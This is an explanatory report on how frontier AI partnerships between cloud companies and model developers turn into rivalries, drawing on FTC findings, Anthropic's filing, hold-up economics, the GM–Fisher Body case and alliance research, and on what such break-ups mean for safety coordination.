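# How frontier AI partnerships turn into rivalries, and what that does to safety coordination

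## What frontier AI partnerships are and how they end

A frontier AI partnership is a long-term contract between separate companies in which one supplies money, computing power or customers and the other supplies AI models or the rights to use them. The supplier of the models is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains general-purpose AI at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both grew under such contracts. Their main partners have been Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres.

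Some of these contracts have since loosened, and companies that once planned together now compete for customers. This matters to the public as well as to shareholders, because frontier developers also exchange safety information, test each other's models and sometimes accept common limits on what they develop or release. These arrangements, known as safety coordination, depend on companies that may have little reason to trust each other.

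Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from two sets of documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their dealings. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes three partnerships largely as they stood in September 2024. It is heavily redacted and often refers to "at least one partnership" without naming it, so it shows what kinds of terms were in use more clearly than which companies agreed to them. Then in October 2026 Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing and attached a number of its contracts.

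### Why the two sides need each other

Developers come to cloud companies first for chips. Training a large model means splitting the calculation across many specialised chips that constantly pass results to one another. FTC staff also list networking, cooling and electricity among the requirements. In 2023 some developers reportedly waited months for suitable servers. Developers also need money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a current model cost close to $1 billion to train, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A start-up cannot earn that much before it has a model to sell, so it needs an investor, and one that already owns data centres can provide both the money and the computing power.

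Spending on computing has kept growing. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, about half of that quarter's revenue, and has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Cloud partnerships also help AI developers reach customers. Many businesses already buy software through a cloud provider and can use the same account to buy a model from its catalogue. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

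The cloud companies get models to sell and to build into their own products. They also get fees for the use of their data centres, shares in a fast-growing company and often a cut of its sales. Much of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud fees, which FTC staff call circular spending. One company noted in its internal documents that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines the partner had been using to somebody else or use them itself. Having that option gives it some protection against what economists call hold-up, in which one partner uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms.

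Cloud companies also learn a great deal from these partnerships. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the computing that future AI would need. At least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. The documents show two different attitudes to this knowledge. In some, a cloud company treated the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, which means it was planning to become a rival from the day it signed. In others, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for the same technology twice, and preferred to rely on the partner.

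None of this is unique to AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. It describes a familiar trade-off in which firms specialise because it is efficient, but specialisation gives power to whoever controls a scarce input. The contracts set out in advance how the partners may use that power.

### The usual terms

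Exclusivity stops a partner from dealing with others in a stated field. It can require the developer to rent all its computing from one company or sell its models through only one cloud. A milder version is parity, under which the developer may sell elsewhere but must treat its partner's cloud at least as well. In one partnership that FTC staff examined, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before it appeared on its partner's.

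A right of first refusal on computing is looser than exclusivity. The developer may buy capacity from another supplier, but only after giving its partner the chance to provide it. Many contracts add a spending commitment, a minimum that the developer must buy. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

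An intellectual property licence lets the partner use the developer's models, and in some cases the code and methods behind them. It also protects the partner if the developer fails. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

A revenue share pays one partner a percentage of the other's sales, sometimes with a ceiling or an end date. An equity stake gives the investor part of the company's value, but not necessarily a say in running it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a contract attached to the filing caps Amazon's holding at 12%.

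A non-compete clause bars a partner from building a rival product. For example, a cloud company might promise a developer that it won't train its own frontier model. Exclusivity and non-compete clauses do the most to keep partners from becoming competitors. A revenue share or a shareholding has a milder effect, because it gives each side a reason to want the other to do well.

### The main partnerships

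| Partners | Began | Who supplies what |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 2019 | Microsoft: money, computing, customers. OpenAI: models |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 2023 | Amazon: money, computing, its own chips, customers. Anthropic: models, help with chip design |
| Google and Anthropic | 2023 | Google: money, computing, its own chips, customers. Anthropic: models |
| Apple and OpenAI | 2024 | OpenAI: ChatGPT inside Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple: access to its users |
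| Amazon and OpenAI | 2026, after an earlier cloud contract | Amazon: money, computing, customers. OpenAI: models |
| Apple and Google | 2026 | Google: Gemini models for the new Siri. Apple: access to its users |

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI has had the most publicised troubles, but it is still a very large business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft has also released its own frontier models, which *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links to its new freedom to compete directly with OpenAI.

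Amazon and Google have moved closer to Anthropic. EconoTimes calculated from Amazon's accounts that it had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the chips draw. Google secured the right to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price, and Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

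Anthropic remains wary of its partners despite their close ties. In its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, it warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, and that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun arranging to lease data centres from other firms so that it depends less on the three.

The table also understates how much the partnerships overlap. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. In return, Amazon became the only outside cloud provider to distribute OpenAI's platform for business customers. OpenAI therefore granted Amazon a narrower exclusivity while Microsoft's older one was still formally in force.

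Apple's arrangements are simpler because it buys in models and supplies no computing, but they have gone less well. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, but users had to opt in through several steps (MacRumors, *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (Mendes, 2026) describes court papers in which OpenAI complained that the integration had "dramatically underperformed". By then Apple had chosen Google's Gemini to power the new Siri (Gulf News, *Apple bets on AI again*, June 2026).

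### What people mean by a break-up

News reports use "break-up" and "split" for at least four different events, which have different consequences.

The mildest ending is a loosening of terms, in which the partners drop or rewrite a clause but neither gains new freedom to compete. In 2024, for example, Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft could then see less of the board's work, but the rest of the relationship stayed much the same.

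Partners can also start to compete while still doing business together. The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026 lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud and makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, but Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder.

Full separation means the trade stops as well, and any shareholding ends or becomes purely financial. This is hard for a developer and its cloud company, because spending commitments run for years and software tuned to one company's chips takes work to move. Partners can also quarrel without fully separating. OpenAI considered suing Apple over the Siri deal, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026), and ended up complaining about the deal in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company had brought against them both.

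Finally, one partner may absorb the other. It may buy the other outright, or hire most of its staff and license its technology, which leaves little to carry on independently. FTC staff found that some of the companies they studied had recognised in their own documents that a cloud company might one day acquire its AI developer partner, while others were less receptive to the idea.

In this report, dissolution means the loss of the terms that kept partners from competing, since this loss is what matters for rivalry. It can happen while other dealings between the partners continue. Partners who compete while still trading have dissolved their partnership, as have partners who were bound by such terms and then separated fully. Giving up a board seat is not dissolution. Neither is absorption, which ends both the partnership and any chance of rivalry between the partners.

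Competition between partners is also poor evidence, by itself, that a partnership has ended. Google was training its own large models before it invested in Anthropic and never stopped, so the two companies were rivals from the start. To tell whether competition marks a change in a partnership, one has to know what the contract previously forbade, and those terms are usually secret.

### From dissolution to safety

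The worry is that these break-ups weaken safety coordination through a series of steps. When a partnership dissolves, a partner becomes free to train frontier models, which increases the number of separate developers (fragmentation). Each developer then faces more race pressure, meaning it gains more from moving faster because a rival may otherwise get there first. Companies in a hurry put less into safety coordination, which takes time and can expose secrets. Each step is plausible, but any of them may fail to happen.

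A partner that becomes independent may not add to the number of frontier developers. It may lack the researchers or chips to reach the frontier, or it may already have been training models. It may also switch to another existing developer, as Apple did when it turned to Google. Microsoft looks like a case where the number increases, but only if its own models are close to the best.

Adding developers does not necessarily increase the pressure either. A newcomer two years behind gives the leaders little reason to hurry. Each capable rival that joins the race also lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which can make spending heavily to move faster less attractive. Which of these effects is larger depends on how far apart the developers are and how much coming first is worth.

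Whether competitive pressure weakens coordination is just as uncertain. Rivals in a hurry may still share warnings, because a serious accident at one company would expose all of them to suspicion and regulation. Governments can also require some disclosures. Coordination can break down even without a race, for instance if companies fear that agreeing to hold back a product would violate competition law.

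Partners may also have safety arrangements with each other, in the contract or alongside it. When Microsoft left OpenAI's board, a company spokesperson said that regular meetings with stakeholders would ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". If a channel like that closes when a partnership ends, safety coordination suffers immediately, even though the number of developers has not changed.

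The race between AI developers can be a cause of break-ups as well as a result. A developer under heavy race pressure wants more computing power than any single partner can deliver, so it pushes to end exclusivity. According to a news report that FTC staff cite, OpenAI's leaders were saying as early as October 2024 that Microsoft did not supply servers fast enough. When a partnership breaks up for this reason, keeping the partners together would have done little to slow the race.

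## Why dependence on a partner leads firms to build their own alternative

A developer that outgrows its partner's data centres has reason to look for capacity elsewhere. But companies also prepare alternatives to partners that have delivered everything they promised, because they worry about what those partners might demand later. Economists have studied this worry since the 1970s, with examples from printing, oil and car manufacturing, mainly to explain why a firm would buy its supplier instead of just the supplier's goods. Their answers also help to explain why a firm that can't or doesn't want to buy its partner builds its own version of what the partner provides.

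### What a partner can take

Hold-up begins with relationship-specific investment, spending that is worth much more inside one partnership than anywhere else. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) showed how to measure what the investor stands to lose. In its example, a printer installs a press and leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Paying off the press costs the printer $4,000 a day and running it costs $1,500, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the printer has to pay the $4,000 whatever happens. A second publisher nearby would pay only $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

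In economics, an installed asset's quasi-rent is what it earns above its salvage value. Here the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day after running costs, and the first publisher can take almost $2,000 of it by finding an excuse to cut its payment to just above $3,500. The printer will keep printing at that price because every alternative is worse.

The printer can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that has to come out tonight can't wait for another press, so the printer can claim that the machine has broken down and ask for more money. The threat of delay works even if the publisher has a good contract and would eventually win in court. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use any suitable press in the country, generally don't.

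Firms that foresee this danger spend money on protection. A publisher might keep standby presses that it would not otherwise need, or a printer might choose less specialised equipment. Bargaining may only move money from one firm to another, but these precautions use up real resources. A cloud company takes the same kind of precaution, at great expense, when it trains its own model in case its partner becomes difficult.

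Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, made the problem part of a broader theory of when firms buy on the market, sign long contracts or do the work themselves. Transaction costs are the costs of arranging and policing a deal, as opposed to producing the goods. Williamson expected them to depend on how uncertain the future is, how often the parties trade and how specific their investments are to the relationship. An ordinary market purchase is enough for standard goods. Specialised goods need a contract with some way of settling disputes, such as arbitration, and if the parties trade in them regularly, putting both stages of production under one owner may be cheaper.

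Many firms may compete for a contract, but once it is signed, the winner acquires equipment and experience that no other firm has, and neither side can easily find an equally good partner elsewhere. Experience can matter as much as machinery. Williamson repeats the philosopher Michael Polanyi's story of a machine for blowing light bulbs that Hungarian workers ran for a year without making one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

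None of this would matter if everyone were honest, because the partners could promise to behave responsibly whenever something unexpected came up. Williamson's theory therefore assumes some opportunism, which he defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". Only some partners need to behave this way, as long as a firm can't tell in advance which ones will.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

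A merger doesn't obviously solve the problem, since a difficult supplier may become a difficult employee. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* and answered that ownership determines who decides what the contract leaves open. Long contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation in advance. The owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, which cover every decision about its use that the contract hasn't given to someone else. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides.

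In their model, two managers first invest and later bargain over whatever the contract left open. Both know all the facts and bargaining costs nothing, so they always reach the efficient decision, and the second print run goes ahead. Ownership affects how they divide the profit, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand. Buying a partner gives the buyer more reason to invest but gives the partner's manager, who has lost control, less. A merger is worthwhile only when the gain from the buyer's extra investment exceeds the loss from the partner's reduced investment.

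*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) shows that ownership can also change the behaviour of people who own nothing. Suppose a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree, and a three-way split leaves the chef with 80, which doesn't cover the cost of learning. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which makes learning the cuisine worthwhile.

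AI researchers' skills are worth most when they have access to a huge computing cluster. If another company owns the cluster, it can refuse them access or ask for a share of the results in return. This gives an AI developer a reason to control its own data centres even if renting is cheaper.

### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company spends 10 on a data centre for one developer, and together they can earn 15 from it. If they fall out, the cloud company can earn 3 by renting the data centre to others, and the developer earns nothing. These amounts are their outside options. If they haven't agreed a binding price, they will bargain after the data centre is built. Staying together earns them 12 more than separating, and if they split that gain equally, the cloud company gets 3 + 6 = 9, which is 1 less than it spent. A company that expects this won't build, and the partners miss out on a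 total profit of 5.

Suppose the cloud company also spends 1 on its own model. The model is worse than the developer's, but good enough that the data centre would earn 8 without the developer.

| | Data centre only | Data centre and own model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company spends | 10 | 11 |
| Its outside option | 3 | 8 |
| Half of the gain from staying together | 6 | 3.5 |
| Cloud company receives | 9 | 11.5 |
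| Cloud company's profit | −1 | 0.5 |
| Developer receives | 6 | 3.5 |
| Joint surplus | 5 | 4 |

With the fallback, the cloud company builds the data centre. The joint surplus is 4 instead of 5, but 5 was not achievable, because the company would not have built without the fallback. Even the developer is better off, with 3.5 instead of nothing.

This result depends on the numbers. If the model cost more than 1.5, the cloud company would lose money and wouldn't build the data centre. If it could bargain for 60% of the gain instead of half, it would receive 10.2 and would build the data centre without a fallback. Under an equal split, each extra unit of outside option brings the company half a unit in the bargaining, so a fallback pays for itself if it raises the outside option by more than twice its cost. That remains true even if the company would have built the data centre anyway, but the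 fallback then only moves money from the developer to the cloud company, and its cost is a net loss for the two together.

The developer can also improve its outside option. If it finds a second cloud company that would leave it with 5, the gain from staying together shrinks to 2. The first cloud company then receives its outside option of 8 plus half of that gain, for a total of 9, which is less than the 11 it spent. The first cloud company might respond by training a better model. Once the two outside options add up to more than 15, the partners are better off apart.

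So far the cloud company has used its model only as a threat. But most of a model's cost comes before the first sale, so a company that has already paid it has good reason to sell the model to customers too. It can then end up competing with its partner even if neither company planned it. Partners also learn from each other, which makes a fallback cheaper to build.

### How specific the investments are

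The example depends heavily on assuming that the data centre would earn only 3 without the developer. If the cloud company could rent it out for more than 5, it would cover its costs without a model. Chips are useful to many customers, and FTC staff found that one cloud company was counting on being able to rent out its partner's machines. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, go further and treat computing as a generic asset that gives nobody much advantage, since "anyone can rent compute". But they are writing about companies that sell AI products to professionals such as accountants and lawyers, which need far less computing than a frontier developer.

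Standard equipment can become specific to one customer when there is enough of it. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), lists several kinds of specificity, including location, brand, timing, human skill and dedicated assets, which a supplier would not have built without one large customer. A data centre that draws several gigawatts is a dedicated asset in this sense, even if every chip in it is standard. Which partner is at risk depends on the chip market. While chips are scarce, the cloud company can quickly replace the developer, but the developer can't easily replace the cloud company. In a glut, the cloud company would struggle to find another customer for that much capacity.

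For developers, delay is probably the more serious problem. Another cloud provider might have equally good chips next year, but a developer that loses six months of training may lose its lead. Like a newspaper, and unlike a book publisher, it can't easily wait for another supplier. A developer can reduce this risk by writing software that runs on several companies' chips. Williamson notes that firms can generally choose less specialized designs if they accept worse performance.

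Cloud companies depend on developers for the models inside their products. Redirecting a product's requests to another model may take very little work, but making the product perform as well as before can take much more, because its builders have written instructions, tests and tools around the old model's behavior. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of lock-in using a mathematical model with two periods. In the first, a company pays a fee to use a developer's model and adapts it for customers, gaining experience that lowers the cost of adapting the same family of models next time. In the second, a rival developer appears.

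When this learning is strong enough, the first developer charges a low fee early on so that the customer builds up experience that will make it stay later. If the customer can reuse that experience with other models, the developer has more trouble keeping it. A cloud company can therefore partly protect itself by investing in skills and tests that work for any model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) adds that many businesses now put routing software between their products and the models, which makes switching easier.

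On balance, models look easier to replace than data centres, provided that a rival model is good enough. When only one developer has a good enough model, the cloud company's problem is that developer's monopoly power rather than hold-up. Klein and colleagues make this distinction when they separate monopoly profits from quasi-rents. A developer with by far the best model can charge everyone a high price, including new customers who have sunk nothing into the relationship. Satya Nadella has testified about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, but dependence can mean exposure to either problem. Training its own model helps a company with both, so the decision to train one is weak evidence that the company feared hold-up in particular.

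### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have argued for decades over the standard example of hold-up, General Motors' (GM) acquisition of Fisher Body, but they agree on the outline. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at Fisher's cost plus 17.6%. GM also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, and it bought the rest in 1926.

In the 1978 account by Klein and colleagues, the exclusive contract solved one hold-up problem and created another. Fisher had to buy machinery to make GM's bodies, and exclusivity kept GM from threatening to take its orders elsewhere. When demand for closed cars jumped, Fisher made far more bodies with each machine but kept the same percentage markup, so GM thought it was overpaying. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to GM's. Klein and colleagues write that GM found the relationship "intolerable" by 1924.

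Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article started this field, rejects this story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), writing, "There was no holdup." He found that Fisher had not put its plants far from GM's. He later counted eight new body plants that Fisher built close to GM between 1922 and 1925, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006). His counterexample was A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee, largely on equipment specific to GM's cars, and shipped them hundreds of miles to Michigan. It remained independent and on good terms with GM for decades.

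Coase had thought of the hold-up explanation in 1932. He lost confidence in it after businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the risk. For instance, a customer could buy the specialised machine and leave it in the supplier's factory.

*The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) also concludes that GM and Fisher Body trusted each other before they merged. It argues that GM wanted the merger in order to coordinate production and inventories better, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly.

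Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that the contract worked well from 1919 to 1924, when Fisher built or bought 14 assembly plants, 12 of them near GM. But he maintains that Fisher held up GM in 1925 and 1926 by refusing to build an important plant in Flint, Michigan. He explains the change with what he calls the self-enforcing range of a contract, within which partners keep to the spirit of the deal because their reputations are worth more than they could gain by exploiting its wording. The surge in demand made exploiting the wording more profitable.

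That theory is reasonable, but the account of when the relationship broke down has changed. The 1978 article describes GM as fed up by 1924, which falls within the period Klein now describes as a success. Fisher Body is therefore a poor basis for claims about AI. The wider evidence is stronger. Williamson counts more than 800 tests of transaction-cost theory by 2006 and describes the results as broadly supportive. But a link between specialised assets and mergers doesn't prove that hold-up caused the mergers, because companies with closely connected factories may also merge to make production easier to plan.

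Coase describes an earlier episode that more closely resembles AI partnerships. Around 1913 the Fisher brothers feared that Ford and GM would start making their own car bodies. They set up an engine company so they could enter the car business, and made truck engines to hide their plan. By 1919 GM was worried too, because it relied on the brothers for bodies and they might not renew their contract. It then learned that carmakers in Cleveland were negotiating with them, though Coase doubts that this mattered as much as some historians think. GM bought its 60% stake that year. Neither company had yet exploited the other, but the possibility was enough to lead the Fishers to prepare to make cars and GM to buy into its supplier.

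### What each remedy protects

Exclusivity protects the partner that makes the specialised investment. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, stresses that GM gave up its power over Fisher before Fisher built the extra capacity. GM could then no longer leave if Fisher performed badly. A developer that promises to rent all its computing from one cloud company makes the same concession, and has little recourse if that company then builds more slowly than the developer would like. Exclusivity may still not be enough to protect the cloud company. In the worked example, the cloud company gets only 9 even though the developer has no other supplier.

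A long contract with a guaranteed payment would work better there. If the developer commits in advance to pay between 10.5 and 11.5, both partners do better than with the fallback, and the cloud company doesn't need to train a model. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three cloud suppliers serve this purpose, but they also leave Anthropic with the risk that demand for its models is lower than expected.

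Guarantees can also be weaker than they look. In the 1970s Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts had still not decided the cases, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than they were owed under the contracts. Concern for its reputation can encourage a partner to keep its commitments, but less so towards the end of a relationship, when it has little future business left to lose.

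Shares in a partner protect a firm from hold-up less than they seem to. If the cloud company in the example owns a quarter of the developer, the developer can bargain the price down to 7 and keep 8. The cloud company's quarter of that 8 then brings its total back to 9. Hart and Moore distinguish a right to some of a company's profits from control over its assets. In GM's case, the brothers refused to give up control, so the partners put GM's shares into a five-year voting trust that kept it from using its majority, as *The holdup game* (2020) explains. A stake does protect an investor if its partner succeeds with someone else. But it also means that a lot of the investor's money depends on decisions it can't make, as is true for the cloud companies that hold Anthropic's non-voting stock.

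Using a second supplier protects the buyer. Hydari and Muzaffar recommend that AI product companies work with several of the general-purpose agents that bring them customers, and invest mainly in things that keep their value whichever agent they work with. But a second supplier gives the first less reason to invest. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by using several clouds and committing to large minimum payments to each. A cloud company can likewise offer models from several developers. If those models are good enough, the company gets much of the protection of training its own, without adding another developer to the race.

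Merger is the most complete remedy because it puts both sets of assets under one owner. But it also takes control away from the people who ran the acquired company, and Grossman and Hart would expect them to put in less effort. Williamson doubts that a buyer's promise to interfere only when it helps everyone would last, since the buyer controls the accounts and can move profits around. Researchers can also leave after the merger. Freeland, in *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM's purchase of Fisher created a hold-up problem where there had been none.

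Xu and colleagues also examine a merger between a developer and the company that adapts its model. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it invests more in adaptation. But in the main version of their analysis, it also commits to one model and misses out if a rival's model turns out to be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises both profits and consumer welfare when model-specific learning is strong enough, and can lower them when it is weak. The case for such a merger weakens as models become easier to swap.

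### When a supplier also competes

A partner may have something to fear besides a higher price. If its supplier sells a competing product, the supplier can gain by giving it worse service. Economists call this foreclosure. Besanson models a company that sells access to its AI model while also selling its own application built on it. The company gives rivals slower or less reliable service than its own application gets when

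α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the supplier's gain from the difference in service. It grows with the share of an application's quality that depends on the model (α) and with the supplier's profit margin on its own application (m). It also depends on that application's market share (s₀) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access-fee income the supplier loses. That loss depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival is in the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η), and the quality rivals now receive (q).

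The term η matters most for partnerships because it covers customers that switch suppliers as well as those that go out of business. A supplier gains less from mistreating a customer that can easily leave. A company with a fallback can therefore get better service from its partner, even if it never uses the fallback.

Besanson's estimates for April 2026 suggest that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to disadvantage rivals. Anthropic had little incentive to do so in consumer products but more in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with other companies' products built on Anthropic's models. The comparisons are rough and rest partly on judgement, and Besanson's model assumes a single dominant supplier, although large customers could choose among at least three. The same logic should apply to a cloud company that rents chips to a developer while training its own models,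 since the developer can't use any chips the cloud company keeps for itself.

Besanson treats restricted access to the best models as a separate kind of foreclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while everyone else could buy the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. Competition among models anyone can buy does little to reduce the advantage of those with access to a better one. Anthropic limited the release on security grounds, but the effect on excluded companies is the same whatever the reason. Unless another supplier has an equally good model, they have a strong incentive to train their own.

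## Earlier technology alliances whose partners became competitors

A company that wants to replace its partner also needs the skills to do so, and an alliance is a good place to learn them. Management researchers began studying this around 1990, when many American managers suspected that Japanese firms were using joint ventures (companies owned by two or more firms) to acquire their partners' skills.

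### How partners learn from each other

In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) examined nine international alliances in detail. Some partners learned much more than others, and the faster learner gained bargaining power because it needed the other less. Hamel traced the difference to how much a firm wanted to learn, how well it could absorb new skills and how open its partner was. How people worked together day to day seemed to matter more than the alliance's legal form. The study shows that unequal learning can shift bargaining power between partners, but nine alliances are too few to estimate how often it does.

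Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) turned the idea into a theory in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, without presenting new data. They distinguished common benefits from private ones. *The Scope of Alliances* defines common benefits as those that go to all participants collectively, and private benefits as those that only some receive. If a cloud company and an AI developer sell a model together, the profit they share is a common benefit. If the cloud company uses what it has learned to train its own model, it gains a private benefit.

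An alliance is most competitive when a firm's private benefits are large compared with the common ones. That ratio depends partly on how much business the firm does outside the alliance, which Khanna and colleagues measure as relative scope. A firm whose whole business lies inside the alliance has little other use for what it learns, while a conglomerate may have dozens of uses. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objected that these simple economic models are somewhat removed from how companies manage alliances.

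*Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997), also a theoretical paper, gives the clearest account of how learning ends an alliance. A foreign company entering a new country typically needs a local partner that knows the market. Once the company has learned enough about the market, it no longer depends on the partner, and the original bargain is obsolete. Inkpen and Beamish call a venture unstable if the partners' relationship changes in a major way that at least one of them considers unplanned and premature.

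A firm that foresees its partner becoming a competitor will be careful about what it shares. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) describes Nypro's work with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. The two engineering teams had to work closely together, but Nypro's managers resisted merging them further. Much of Nypro's technology was kept as trade secrets rather than patented. Vistakon's engineers might take those secrets to Nypro's competitors, or Vistakon might use them to develop another way of making lenses. Even if neither happened, Vistakon would know enough about Nypro's costs and methods to bargain harder over the next contract.

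Arora and colleagues' model makes the problem precise. Two firms, F and A, decide whether to share knowledge, which costs them I in total, split equally. If they share, their joint project is worth V, but each can also walk away with what it has learned and earn π<sub>F</sub> or π<sub>A</sub> alone. Suppose they divide the gain from staying together equally. A then receives

(V + π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>F</sub>) ÷ 2

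and will share only if this covers its half of the cost, which means that V − I must be at least π<sub>F</sub> − π<sub>A</sub>. In other words, the project's net value has to exceed the difference between what the two firms could earn alone.

For example, let V be 10 and I be 4, and suppose that F could earn 7 alone after learning from A, while A could earn nothing. A would receive 1.5 for knowledge that cost it 2 to share, so A refuses and the project never happens. If F could limit what it learns, so that it could earn only 3 alone, A would receive 3.5 and agree. F would receive 6.5, for a profit of 4.5, instead of nothing. F therefore does better by learning less, provided that A can see that the limit is real.

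Arora and colleagues doubt the advice to learn as much as possible from a partner while revealing as little as possible. They point out that Toyota willingly taught its manufacturing methods to General Motors, a competitor, and that earlier studies found few firms that seemed to be racing to learn more than their partners. They also cite the objection that a firm likely to lose such a race would have no reason to enter it.

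Research also did not support the suspicion that Japanese firms used joint ventures to exploit their American partners. Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, assembled a full set of Japanese firms with joint ventures in the United States and followed the ventures over time. The Japanese partners did not behave as they would have if exploitation had been their aim. Learning can turn a partner into a rival, but it would be a mistake to assume that most partners intend this.

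### How often alliances end, and how often anyone planned it

Alliances often end. In *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*, Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998) report that well-known earlier studies found that between one-third and two-thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up. Ordinary subsidiaries also close or change hands, and Hennart, Kim and Zeng therefore compared the two, using 355 Japanese stakes in American manufacturers. Japanese parents were more likely to give up stakes in joint ventures than in wholly owned subsidiaries, but only because they sold them more often. Joint ventures were no more likely to be liquidated. Contracts often provide for a sale to a partner, so a short life doesn't necessarily mean failure.

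Consultants' figures on joint ventures agree about sales but differ on how long ventures last. Ankura's *Joint Venture Exits* (2022) says that one partner buys out the other in about 65% of cases and that the median lifespan is 10 years, which has changed little for decades. Ankura's *Running for the Exits* (2020) says that ventures formed in the late 1980s tended to last about 15 years, and those formed between 2005 and 2009 only 6. If the 2020 comparison covers only ventures that had already ended, it exaggerates the decline, because the longest-lived recent ventures would still have been running.

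Most AI partnerships rest on contracts and minority shareholdings, which makes joint ventures a questionable guide to them. The better comparison is Lunnan and Haugland's (2002) study, *Survival, Short-Term and Long-Term Performance of Strategic Alliances*. They asked Norwegian engineering companies to describe their most important alliance and used 100 of the replies, all about alliances based on contracts alone. Five years later, 66 of the alliances still existed, and 25 of the other 34 had ended abruptly, before the agreed time. Because all the alliances were already running when the study began, it missed any that had collapsed early.

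Lunnan and Haugland also tested the theory that investments specific to a relationship hold it together, and found no effect on abrupt endings. They suggest these alliances may have had too little such investment to make a difference. Alliances were less likely to end abruptly if the company considered them important to its own development. Managers' satisfaction at the start did not correlate significantly with their satisfaction five years later.

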